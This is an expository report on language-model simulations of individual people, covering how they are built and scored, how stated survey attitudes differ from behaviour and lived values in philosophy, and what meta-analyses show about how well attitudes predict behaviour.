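# Stated Survey Attitudes and Lived Values as Targets of Person Simulation

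## How a person is simulated and what the simulation is asked to predict

A person simulation is a language model that receives information about one real person and then answers questions, or makes choices, as that person would. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives, which is called the prompt. Researchers also call person simulations digital twins, generative agents or AI surrogates. The wider practice includes simulating types of people as well as individuals. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as generating "accurate and verifiable" data that a researcher can use as if human subjects had supplied it. Researchers mostly verify a person simulation by putting the same survey question to the person and the model and checking whether the two answers agree.

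### A survey attitude item

An attitude item is a survey question or statement with a fixed set of answers, used to find out how a respondent evaluates something. Many of the items in simulation studies come from the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has used to track American public opinion since 1972. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, the survey's staff avoid changing a question's wording once they have asked it, so that answers from different decades stay comparable. Respondents now answer face to face, online or, if necessary, by phone.

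The 2024 questionnaire (NORC, 2024) includes the statement "Family life often suffers because men concentrate too much on their work." The respondent picks one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. Other items use different scales. On the environment, for example, the respondent chooses whether the country is spending too little, too much or about the right amount.

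The overwork statement is about men and families in general. A man who strongly agrees with it has not told NORC how many hours he works or whether he would take less pay to work fewer. He may be thinking of his father. Another man may disagree and still leave work at four every day to collect his children. The item suits its purpose of measuring opinion across a country, but a problem arises when a researcher treats one man's answer as a record of what he is like.

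### From a person's own words to a predicted answer

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2026), Park, Zou and colleagues describe the full procedure they ran on 1,052 American adults. Most other versions are variations on it.

The researchers first collect material about each person, and they compare five kinds. The least detailed is a line listing five demographic attributes. The second is a short paragraph in which participants describe themselves, and the third is their answers to other survey questions. The fourth is the transcript of a two-hour spoken interview, in which an AI interviewer follows an existing script that opens by asking for the participant's life story. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The fifth combines the transcript and the survey answers.

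The material then goes into a prompt that starts with a general instruction to simulate a specific real respondent, using only what can be inferred from the material. The material follows, with tags marking each part. An instruction to "predict how this person answered the following survey questions" comes next, with up to four questions and their answer options. The model has to repeat one of the options word for word, or give a number in the permitted range, so that a program can score the reply without interpreting it.

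In an invented example, a 52-year-old electrician spent some minutes of his interview talking about his father, who was never home. The model has to predict his answer to the overwork item. The prompt contains everything he told the interviewer, including the passage about his father, but not his answer to the item. The model returns "Agree", and the researchers count a hit if he also ticked "Agree". Accuracy is the share of predictions that are hits, across all items and participants.

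*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built simulations from a long-running German household panel, gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answered 5 on a seven-point scale and the simulation predicts 6, the prediction scores 0.833 because it is off by one step out of a possible six. On the five-point overwork item, predicting "agree" for a man who ticked "strongly agree" would score 0.75 under this rule and 0 under exact matching. Accuracy percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking the scoring rule behind each.

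The procedure makes sense only if the prompt does not already contain the answer. Park and colleagues removed the target questions from the survey answers they supplied, and for a personality inventory they removed every question on the same trait. They also screened all 54,694 pairings of GSS items with interview questions for duplicate or near-duplicate wording, and dropped 27 items. By the researchers' count, participants still gave the answer outright in their interviews for roughly 10% of the scored items, and for roughly 40% they said enough for a reader to infer it. For example, if a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. If those two groups of items do not overlap, about half of the items remain, and for these the model presumably relies on how people of that general description tend to answer.

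Many builders use a long survey instead of an interview. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the model receives a person's whole survey transcript and predicts answers that the researchers have held back. The data set in that study, Twin-2K-500, pairs 500 input questions with 88 held-out ones for more than two thousand people. Builders can also have the survey history condensed into a profile first, and *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) compares such profiles with the raw transcript. In a similar comparison, Kinzinger and Hartmann found that when they supplied all the information they had, the raw history of questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a narrative summary for each of their three models. A summary is easier for a human to inspect, but using one may reduce accuracy.

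The wording of the instruction also matters because it shows what kind of data the builders think they have. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) gives the model a participant's answers to open and closed questions and tells it to use them "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Some of those answers may describe behaviour, but they are all self-reports, and nobody observed the participant shopping.

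### One person or a population

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two practices that look alike. In the first, the researcher gives the model a few background characteristics and asks how that type of person would respond. Anthis and colleagues quote a typical prompt of this kind, "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". In the second, the researcher gives the model an archive of one person's answers, interviews and other information, and asks how that individual would respond. In this report, "person simulation" refers only to the second practice.

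Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that researchers can combine simulations of individuals into any group they define, but cannot break a simulated "40-year-old Hispanic man" down into the actual men he represents.

Simulations that reproduce a group's totals do not necessarily predict its members' answers correctly, or the reverse. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 agree with an item and 40 disagree, and that their simulations also split 60 to 40. If all 40 simulated disagreements belong to people who agreed, then the 40 people who disagreed are all simulated as agreeing, and the simulations are right about only 20 people. Simulations that answer "agree" for everybody are right about 60 people but show a population with no disagreement. Park and colleagues warn that their own method can similarly predict individuals well and still understate how much people differ.

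An election forecast tests a simulation at the level of the population. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that the start-up Aaru simulated the nearly two million people who voted in New York City's mayoral primary, using data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. This result doesn't show how many individual voters Aaru predicted correctly, and the secret ballot makes that hard to check.

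### Prompting and fine-tuning

All the methods described so far use prompting, in which the builder gives a general-purpose model information about the person without changing the model. In fine-tuning, the builder trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its internal parameters.

The examples used for fine-tuning usually come from people other than the one being simulated. Alongside their prompted simulations, which run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' material and answers to the target questions, then tested it on other participants. For the electrician, such a model would have been trained on how hundreds of other interviewed people answered the same item about men and work. A prompted model gets no such training from the study. The fine-tuned model may well predict better, but part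 of its skill comes from training on the questionnaire, and that part may help little with a question nobody has asked before. Larger efforts train on behaviour in experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments.

A builder can also fine-tune a model on one person's speech. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) trains GPT-4.1-mini on conversation transcripts marked for timing and rhythm. The target is the individual's conversational style, so a model could reproduce a man's pauses and favourite phrases exactly and still be wrong about how he would vote.

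### Attitude, preference, behaviour and value

Four words recur in this literature, and writers often slide from one to the next.

An attitude is how favourably or unfavourably a person evaluates something. A stated attitude is the evaluation a person reports when asked, such as an answer to the overwork item. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Attitudes do not determine preferences, since someone can favour both shorter hours and higher pay, and their preference shows only when they must choose between the two. Behaviour is what a person does, as distinct from what they claim to do, expect to do or approve of.

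Value is the hardest of the four to define, and philosophers and psychologists have rival accounts of it. This report defines a lived value as a concern that shows over time in what a person chooses, gives up, attends to and reacts to. Suppose the electrician agrees that men work too much, which is his stated attitude. Offered a choice between a raise and a free Friday, he ranks the Friday higher, which is a preference. Last month he worked four Saturdays, which is behaviour and, taken alone, is evidence against his valuing time away from work. But over ten years he has turned down two promotions that meant travel, he remembers which school concerts he missed, and he is short-tempered in the weeks when he gets home after the children are asleep. Time with his family seems to be a lived value of his despite the month of Saturdays, though no single answer or act would have been enough to establish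 it.

### Who uses these simulations in 2026

Social scientists use simulations mainly to prepare studies. Anthis and colleagues consider them good enough for pilot and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. Hullman and colleagues also accept exploratory use but are stricter about anything beyond it. They argue that a model that has matched past human results may still be systematically wrong in the next study, so a researcher who wants to confirm a hypothesis should combine the model's predictions with a sample of real human answers and correct for the difference statistically.

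Polling organisations are experimenting cautiously with simulated respondents. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025, and that Gallup and the company Simile use these interviews to build simulations. Gallup sees possible uses in testing survey questions, modelling hard-to-reach groups and gauging reactions to something new, but rules out using simulated answers in its published population estimates. It also plans to measure how quickly the predictions lose accuracy as the world changes if the simulations are not updated. Pew Research Center has experimented with AI in place of respondents "for experimental learning only, not for reporting", and holds that the point of polling is to ask real people.

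Simile sells access to its simulations through a web page where customers pick a population and run a simulation, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). The company's head of product, Mihika Kapoor, puts the accuracy between 85% and 99%, depending on the scenario and the population, but this range is hard to interpret without the scoring rule. Customers quoted on Simile's site, including the pharmacy chain CVS Health, the drinks maker Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú, describe testing ideas before real customers see them. Simile's *The Simulation Company* proposes rehearsing policies as well as products before they affect millions of people. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, and a fourth author holds equity in it, although they collected their data before the company existed and participants' consent restricts that data to academic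 use.

The last use is acting on someone's behalf, where the model's choice takes effect. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Anthropic turned each interview into a prompt for an agent, a model that can take actions by itself, and let the agents trade real belongings for a week. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The choice matched his taste but was a mistake as a purchase, which a survey about snowboards would not have revealed.

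In the electrician's case too, the score doesn't show what the simulation captured about him. He ticked "agree" and the simulation returned "agree", and that match would score the same however the model reached it. Perhaps the model found the passage about his father, or perhaps most men of his age and politics give that answer and the interview made no difference. The model may also have learned from his account how much his evenings at home matter to him, and so be able to tell which promotion he would refuse in order to keep them.

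## Deciding whether to simulate answers, behaviour or values

A father of two tells an interviewer that nothing matters more to him than his family. He works seventy hours a week. Someone building a simulation of him has to decide whether it should reproduce his answers, his behaviour or his values. A simulation of his answers should put family first when he is asked in a survey to rank family, work, health and religion. A simulation of his behaviour should predict whether he will go in to work on Saturday. A simulation of his values would help with questions that neither his survey answers nor his timesheets settle, such as which of two jobs he would be glad, ten years from now, to have taken.

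A simulation can correctly predict a person's survey answers, behaviour or values and still get the others wrong. For a man who ranks family first but works late, a model that has learned that similar men nearly always give that answer will match it, but may wrongly predict that he gets home at six. If the model works from his timesheets, it may correctly predict whether he works on Saturday but have no evidence of what he would say. Even a simulation that predicts both his answer and his hours does not establish his values, because men with quite different values give that answer and work those hours.

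### Four explanations of the seventy hours

He may value work more than he admits, perhaps even to himself. He is good at his job, people there need him, and evenings with small children are hard. Or he may have no alternative, because the only employer within reach offers nothing but long shifts. He may also be free to leave at six and intend to every day, but keep answering messages until eight, which philosophers call weakness of will. Or he may work long hours for his family, to pay for a flat near a decent school and for his mother's care. In that case his hours are consistent with what he says he values.

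Asking him again how much his family matters won't distinguish between these explanations, because he would give the same answer under all of them. His choice between two job offers would distinguish them better, especially alongside his reaction to something he has missed.

| Why he works seventy hours | Offer of 45 hours at the same pay | Offer of 45 hours at a third less pay | After missing his daughter's school concert |
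|---|---|---|---|
| He values work more | Refuses, or accepts and fills the time with other work | Refuses | Briefly sorry, cheerful again at his desk |
| He has no alternative | Accepts | Accepts if they can live on it | Resents his employer |
| He is weak-willed | Accepts, then drifts back towards seventy | Accepts, then drifts back | Ashamed, and angry with himself |
| He works for his family | Accepts | Refuses while they need the money | Sad, but thinks he chose rightly |

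The offers would have to be real, because his reply to an imaginary one is only another answer. Even real offers can't separate every explanation. The weak-willed man and the man with no alternative look the same on the day they accept, and only the weak-willed man's shame, or his hours six months later, would tell them apart. More than one explanation can also apply to the same man. He may take on long hours for his children's sake and find after some years that he would miss the office more than he'd like.

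### What his choices reveal

Some economists would set the explanations aside and define the father's preferences by what he does. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) sets out the reasoning behind this approach, which is called revealed preference theory. A person who is seen to choose x and reject y is said to have revealed a preference for x over y, and his utility is defined as a number that is higher for whatever he prefers. On these definitions, anyone whose choices are consistent is maximising his own utility, whether he is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". On this view, the father simply prefers seventy hours to his other options.

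Sen objects that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because we can learn about someone's preferences and welfare in ways other than watching their choices. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise between the chooser's own welfare and other considerations. Sen also points out that the theory is circular, since it explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour. He doesn't think this makes it empty, because a person's choices could turn out to be inconsistent and so refute it. But inconsistency is hard to establish. People like variety, so a single choice is the wrong unit to test, and over a longer period nobody can easily tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. If the father works six Saturdays and turns down the seventh, he may have contradicted himself, changed his preferences, or just had enough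 of working Saturdays.

A later passage of the essay, which the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, says that economists use a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done, and describe what he actually chooses. For the father, these four can easily differ. Shorter hours might be better for his health, and he may think he ought to be home for dinner, but he goes to the office. A builder who trains a simulation on the father's choices and calls the result his "preferences" encourages customers to assume that it captures all four.

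Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment, which Peacock (2019) examines in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, sharpens the problem. In sympathy, another person's welfare directly affects one's own, as when a father feels better because his children are doing well. In commitment, as Peacock reads Sen, the reason for the choice matters, not how much welfare the chooser expects from it. A father who works the same hours acts from commitment if he thinks he owes his children a secure home and would provide it even if it never made him feel any better.

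Peacock also finds in Sen a purely contemplative kind of sympathy, which involves no action. Suppose the father's son makes a friend at school after a lonely year. The father had nothing to do with it, but he is happy for days. His happiness seems to be good evidence of what he values, but a record of his choices would not include it.

Critics of revealed preference theory have argued that it tacitly depends on mental states, above all beliefs, and so defeats its own purpose. Thoma (2020) replies, in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, that the theory needs to appeal to the mind only in describing the options between which a person chooses. That seems right, and the father's case shows why some such appeal is necessary. When he stays at work until nine, he may be choosing overtime pay over an evening at home, or quiet over the children's bedtime. The timesheet is the same either way,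 but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about what he will do if overtime pay ends. If the options are described properly, a behavioural notion of preference may be enough to forecast behaviour, but it doesn't follow that what the father prefers in this sense is what he values.

### Desires he would rather not have

The weak-willed father wants to check his messages at dinner and wishes he didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of the person on this structure. People have first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, and second-order desires about those desires. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to act on his desire for it, so he can intelligibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The father could likewise say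 that the evenings on his phone don't represent him.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, thinks Frankfurt has noticed something real but explained it wrongly. He argues that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. It doesn't explain why the father's wish to be a man who ignores his phone should be any more truly his own than his wish to pick it up. Frankfurt's answer is that a person can commit himself decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to consider desires of a higher order.

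The important difference in Watson's own account is between wanting something and judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing it. Watson therefore distinguishes a person's motivational system, the considerations that move him to act, from his valuational system, the considerations that lead him to judge what he should do, all things considered. He takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that the person would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

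Watson's conditions are stricter than any survey's, so it is not enough to ask the father what he values and write down the reply. Watson observes that a desire can colour a person's judgment while it lasts. At ten at night, with the phone in his hand, the father may sincerely say that this client is worth it, and at breakfast he may regret having thought so. If so, an interviewer who asked him at night would record the wrong value. Watson also warns that upbringing can leave a person with attitudes that sound like values, and with guilt about acting against them, even when the person no longer sees any justification for them. "Family comes first" could be one of these, something the father says because his own parents said it.

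### Are considered statements closer to his values than behaviour is?

There is a serious case for treating a person's considered statements as evidence of their values, even when their behaviour conflicts with them. Behaviour has many causes unrelated to what a person thinks worthwhile, such as hunger, habit, fear, fatigue, debt and an employer's rota. A considered statement can set these aside. It can also cover choices the person has never had the chance to make, such as accepting shorter hours when no employer has offered them. People also have some authority to say what they value. If a father says on reflection that he wants to be home more, it would be strange, and rather insulting, to tell him that his timesheets prove otherwise.

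Watson partly answers this himself. He writes that if a person were never inclined to act on an alleged value when the occasion arose, that would count against its being his value at all. Watson's account also depends heavily on his "cool and non-self-deceptive" condition, which is hard to check, especially from a transcript.

The more unsettling reply is that some people's conduct is better than their principles. In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy raised in a slave-owning society, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's conscience tells him to turn Jim in. He fails to do it, decides that he would feel just as bad if he had, and resolves from then on to do "whichever come handiest at the time". Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality in which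 sympathy wins.

Philosophers disagree about what credit Huck deserves. James Montmarquet argues that Huck's act is not praiseworthy, because Huck lacks the moral belief that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that argument. Nomy Arpaly holds that Huck deserves praise because he is responding to what makes helping Jim right, which is that Jim is a person like himself, even though Huck could not state this as a principle. Some readers of Twain think the philosophers misread the novel and that Huck half recognises his feeling for Jim as moral. Arpaly has answered that her argument doesn't depend on how the novel is read.

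Whether or not Huck deserves praise, a simulation built on his professed principles would do well at predicting his answers to a survey of attitudes to slavery, but it would wrongly predict that he hands Jim over. An agent acting for Huck on those principles would have handed Jim over, which Huck could not bring himself to do. A more ordinary example is a man who tells every interviewer that he is not the family type but has left work early every Thursday for six years to take his niece swimming.

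Bennett's other examples show that feeling is not always the better guide. One is Heinrich Himmler, whose bad principles, on Bennett's account, overrode his sympathy. For someone like him, professed principles predict conduct better than moments of pity do. So a builder cannot decide in advance, for everyone, whether to trust what people say or what they do and feel.

### Saying it sincerely and living it

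The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has spent much of his career studying people who sincerely affirm one thing and live another. His examples concern belief, but one closely resembles the father's case. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) writes that one of the beliefs that matter to him is that his children's happiness is far more important than their academic or financial success. He then asks whether signs of their emotional health generally hearten him more than their good grades do. If they don't, he thinks he hasn't earned the right to say that he fully believes it.

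Schwitzgebel uses "intellectualism" for the view that sincerely endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. He argues that belief also involves acting, reacting and feeling as though the claim were true, even in unguarded moments. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a black student makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel does not answer yes or no to whether she believes the races are equally intelligent. He calls her case "in-between" and thinks an accurate description has to list what she is disposed to do and feel in different circumstances, just as one would describe a computer that is stable except after a print job.

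Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler raise a reasonable objection to Schwitzgebel's view. They hold that belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and that Juliet's reactions are something else, such as habit or association. On their view, the father does believe that family matters most, but fails to act on that belief when he spends his evenings at work. Schwitzgebel answers that this division is too sharp. Habits often adjust to evidence, as when someone who parks in a new place soon starts walking the right way without thinking, and professed opinions often don't, particularly when they are part of a person's self-image. His point about opinions has some force here, because people have particular reason to want their answers about what matters most to them to be true.

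Schwitzgebel admits that the facts don't compel anyone to use "belief" his way. He thinks that when a case could go either way, people should choose the classification that keeps attention on what they care about. He says the word causes trouble because people attribute beliefs partly to report what someone would say and partly to predict and explain what he will do. Usually the two coincide, since a person who believes that a class starts at two will both say so and turn up. A simulation of someone like Juliet or the father can't serve both purposes with one output.

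### Valuing something and thinking it valuable

A person can think something valuable without valuing it himself. Plenty of people agree that opera is a great art and never give it another thought. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, offers an account of what the further ingredients are. To value something, he says, normally involves

- believing that it is valuable;
- being susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on how things stand;
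- experiencing those emotions as merited;
- being disposed to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action when they are relevant.

The emotional part matters most for telling apart men who say the same thing and work the same hours. If the father values his family, he is vulnerable to how they fare. He will be frightened when his son is ill and disappointed when a weekend together falls through, and he won't think these feelings silly. According to Scheffler, when a project becomes less important to someone, the reasons for it seem weaker, he is less eager beforehand and less frustrated when something prevents it, and he doubts more that it is worthwhile. An interviewer could follow these changes in the father over several years.

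Scheffler's lectures are about how much it matters to people that others will live on after them, and he infers that people value things other than their own experiences. He argues that valuing something comes close to wanting it to last, and making a will is one way to act on that wish. The father's will and life insurance are therefore worth asking about, since he pays for the insurance now and will never enjoy the benefit. Much of Scheffler's own evidence is weaker than such actions. He asks his audience to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their deaths, and he concedes that guesses about one's attitudes in such circumstances are of doubtful reliability and impossible to verify. A simulation that predicts how the father would feel if he missed his children's childhood has the same problem.

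Svavarsdóttir (2020) adds attention and stability, treating valuing as an attitude that grounds motivational and emotional dispositions that persist across time and circumstances, along with a disposition to pay attention to the valued thing and whatever seems connected with it. For example, a father who values his children notices when one of them goes quiet at the table, while another man may love his children as sincerely in the abstract and not notice.

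Psychologists usually work at a more general level. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is the most widely used, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. His best-known list has ten, including achievement, security and benevolence, which means care for the people one is close to. The ranking matters because most decisions serve one value at the expense of another, and it is more informative than asking whether family is important, to which almost everybody says yes. But researchers mostly obtain the ranking from questionnaires, so a simulation that reproduces it is still reproducing survey answers. The goals are also too broad to settle the father's case. His seventy hours of work might serve achievement, security, or benevolence if he works for his family's sake, so we couldn't predict whether he will be home for dinner even if we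 knew he ranked benevolence first.

### A working definition

"Lived value" has no settled technical meaning in any of this literature. The working definition given earlier, a concern that shows over time in what a person chooses, gives up, attends to and reacts to, combines parts of several of these accounts. Revealed preference theory relies on what people choose and give up as evidence. Giving things up matters because a concern for which a person has never sacrificed anything has hardly been tested. Attention and persistence over time come from Svavarsdóttir, and reactions come from Scheffler.

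Under this definition, a value is a concern that *shows in* these things, not the pattern of behaviour itself. The same pattern can come from different concerns or from none. The point that behaviour alone does not determine values also has a mathematical version.

Unlike Watson's and Scheffler's accounts, the definition does not require endorsement. If the father arranges his life around being indispensable at work, is delighted when his manager praises him and sulks when a colleague gets the credit, then status is one of his lived values, even if he would be embarrassed to hear it. A builder who required endorsement would have to leave status out of the simulation, which would then fail to predict much of what the father does.

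This choice may seem to make an addiction count as a value, since an unwilling addict chooses the drug, gives things up for it and thinks about it constantly. But his reactions suggest that he doesn't value it. He is ashamed after taking it and would be relieved to lose the craving, whereas someone who values a thing generally wants to go on caring about it. When reactions are mixed, as with a man who is half proud and half ashamed of his hours, it is sensible to record both, as Schwitzgebel does with Juliet.

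### Matching the target to the use

Forecasting opinion requires simulating answers. If the father would rank family above work in a survey, a pollster needs the simulation to do the same, even if work matters more to him in practice. The simulation should therefore be tested against his real survey answers, which doesn't require settling what he values.

A simulation used to forecast action should target behaviour, including the causes of it that the person doesn't endorse. An employer planning next month's rota should expect a man who regularly works Saturdays to keep coming in. His stated attitudes may help the forecast, but how much varies a good deal with the attitude and the act. As long as nothing changes, the forecaster can ignore why he comes in. If the employer cuts overtime pay, his reasons start to matter. He may look for a better-paid job if he works Saturdays for his family,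 but will carry on as before if he does it because he prefers the office. Forecasts under new conditions therefore need some account of his values, or at least his reasons, even though the target is still his behaviour.

Acting for him is different, because copying either his answers or his behaviour could harm him. Suppose an AI agent manages his calendar. If it continues his past pattern, it will keep booking him into seventy-hour weeks, and the weak-willed father will lose even the chance to stop himself. If it goes by his statement that family comes first, it may turn down the overtime that pays for his mother's care. The agent needs to know his lived values and which of them he stands behind, since he might not want anyone to pursue status on his behalf. It also needs the facts of his situation, as the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal showed. Where his words and his life conflict,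 the agent should raise the conflict with him before doing anything that is hard to undo. On how to raise it, Schwitzgebel recommends describing the mixture rather than flatly denying the belief, though he finds the evidence unclear on whether people react badly to hearing that they don't really believe what they say.

The most ambitious use is working out what he would value after reflection. Reflection might change both his present answers and his present life, so neither is the target. He might decide that he has been hiding at work, or that "family first" was his parents' motto and he is content to be a man who loves his job. Huck, with time and better company, might have given up the principles and kept the sympathy. The simulation would have to predict roughly what he would value in Watson's cool moment. But Watson says that coherent life plans are partly a fiction, and that a person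 may face conflicts about which he doesn't know what to say. In such a case there may be no right answer to predict.

Also, no one knows the right answer in advance, and the closest substitute is the person's own later verdict. Schwitzgebel imagines a left-leaning graduate student, Daniel, who insists at thirty that low-paid workers deserve equal respect but spontaneously defers only to professionals. At sixty, after years of bad jobs under bad bosses, Daniel says he didn't believe it deep down at thirty but does now. His verdict is informative, but it came from thirty years of experience as well as reflection, and different experiences might have led him to a different one. A more modest simulation could show the father what he says, what he does and how he seems to feel about it, and let him do the reflecting.

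## Estimating how far a stated attitude predicts behaviour

Social scientists have tried since the 1930s to measure how often people's conduct differs from what they say, and they usually start from Richard LaPiere's study. LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, travelled across the United States between 1930 and 1932 with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was strong and backed by law. University of Frankfurt lecture slides titled *Attitudes and Behaviour* set out his design and counts. The party stopped at 67 hotels, auto camps or tourist homes and 184 restaurants or cafés, 251 places in all. Staff turned them away once, at a "rather inferior auto-camp". LaPiere thought they were treated better than ordinary customers in 72 of the restaurants and cafés.

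Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. About half replied, 128 in all. Of these, 118 answered no, nine were unsure and one answered yes. Since only one place had refused the couple, at least 117 of the 118 that answered no had served them. He also collected 128 replies from establishments he had never visited, and the answers were similar (113 no, 14 unsure, one yes), so the visits probably hadn't influenced the replies.

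The study has well-known flaws. A waiter or desk clerk dealt with the couple, but the owner or manager probably answered the letter, so the study may have compared one person's behaviour with another's stated attitude. Attitudes may also have changed in the six months between the visit and the letter, although they don't usually change that fast. LaPiere's presence may have made staff more willing to serve the couple, but staff also served them 31 times when he was absent. The couple were charming and well dressed, spoke unaccented English, and were "skillful smilers", so owners reading the letter may have pictured different guests.

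The study has a more basic limitation for predicting behaviour. Nearly every owner wrote no and nearly every establishment served the couple, so the study can't show whether the more prejudiced owners were more likely to refuse. It shows that people in general did something other than what they said, which is a difference in level. A forecaster also needs to know the correlation, which measures whether people who say more also do more.

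LaPiere was more interested in the limits of questionnaires than in hypocrisy. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that later writers misread him as reporting a discrepancy between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere considered an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, so the discrepancy was between the owners' real attitudes and what the letter measured. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes his complaint that social attitudes, as researchers obtain them, are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

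The gap between stated attitudes and behaviour can run in either direction, so a builder can't apply a standard correction. LaPiere's owners sounded more prejudiced than their staff behaved. According to the Frankfurt slides, research from the 1980s onwards shows the reverse, with many white people saying they are not prejudiced while landlords still discriminate against applicants with Arab or Black names.

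### What the reviews found

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a person's attitude doesn't help predict the behaviour, and at 1 it predicts the behaviour exactly. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the studies that had measured both. According to a textbook chapter by Frymier, there were 42 of them, on subjects including ethnic groups, jobs and breastfeeding, with correlations from close to zero to .60. The average was about .15, and Wicker concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to what people did than closely related.

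Unreliable questionnaires lower any correlation, but they can't fully explain why attitudes sometimes predict behaviour poorly. In 1964, Festinger described a study in which De Fleur and Westie measured the attitudes of 250 college students towards black people, and scores taken five weeks apart correlated at .96. Under the standard formula for measurement error, scores that reliable could correlate at up to .98 (the square root of .96) with a perfectly measured act. If the students' scores failed to predict their behaviour, inconsistent answers were not the reason.

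Later reviews report a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour than Wicker's did. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, put the correlation in the classic reviews, including Stephen Kraus's from 1995, at around .30. They also combined six meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) of research that measured attitudes first and behaviour later. Across 426 studies, the average correlation was again .30.

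Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, found a much higher figure, .52, across 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants. But they chose studies in which people formed an attitude to something new. Most participants were students in a laboratory, and about half of the conditions concerned things of little importance to them, such as puzzles or videos. In 44% of cases the researchers measured the behaviour immediately after the attitude, and in the rest they waited between 15 minutes and two weeks. Glasman and Albarracín left out surveys, along with attitudes to religion, real political candidates and familiar health behaviours. Their figure comes from situations such as rating a puzzle and then getting a chance to play with it, so it can't be carried over to a father's views about family and work.

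The table below converts each correlation into the share of people a forecaster would place correctly if he predicted that those in the top half on attitude would also be in the top half on behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, that share is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. Random guessing would place 50% correctly.

| What the researchers set against behaviour | Average *r* | People placed in the correct half |
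|---|---|---|
| Attitudes of many kinds (Wicker's review) | .15 | 55% |
| Attitudes measured before the behaviour, 426 studies | .30 | 60% |
| Intentions measured before the behaviour, 465 studies | .42 | 64% |
| Newly formed attitudes, mostly in the laboratory | .52 | 67% |

An average attitude is therefore evidence about behaviour, but only weak evidence for one individual. An older review, *Attitudes and behavior*, reached a similar conclusion. The correlations were large enough to indicate that something causal was going on, but too small for attitude answers to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures".

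Even .30 is probably too high for the items that person simulations usually have to predict. In the studies behind that figure, respondents typically judged a specific act of their own, such as whether "my avoiding red meat" is good or bad, whereas the General Social Survey's statement about overworked men isn't about anything the respondent might do.

A stated attitude adds less to a forecast when the forecaster already knows how the person has behaved. Conner and Norman report that, across 239 studies, the correlation between attitude and behaviour fell from .30 to .14 when researchers took past behaviour into account. The .14 may be slightly too low, because researchers usually measure past and future behaviour in the same way, which inflates the link between them. Still, the father's answer to a question about working hours will add rather little to a forecast of next month's hours if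 a builder already has his timesheets for last year.

Many of these studies also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, a meta-analysis from 2021, separates intentions, reported behaviour and actual behaviour. Attitudes correlated at .57 with intentions to save energy and at .31 with reported behaviour. For actual behaviour, the estimate was .34, with a plausible range from −.10 to .67. That range is too wide to establish either that attitudes have no effect on actual energy use or that they have the same effect as on reported use.

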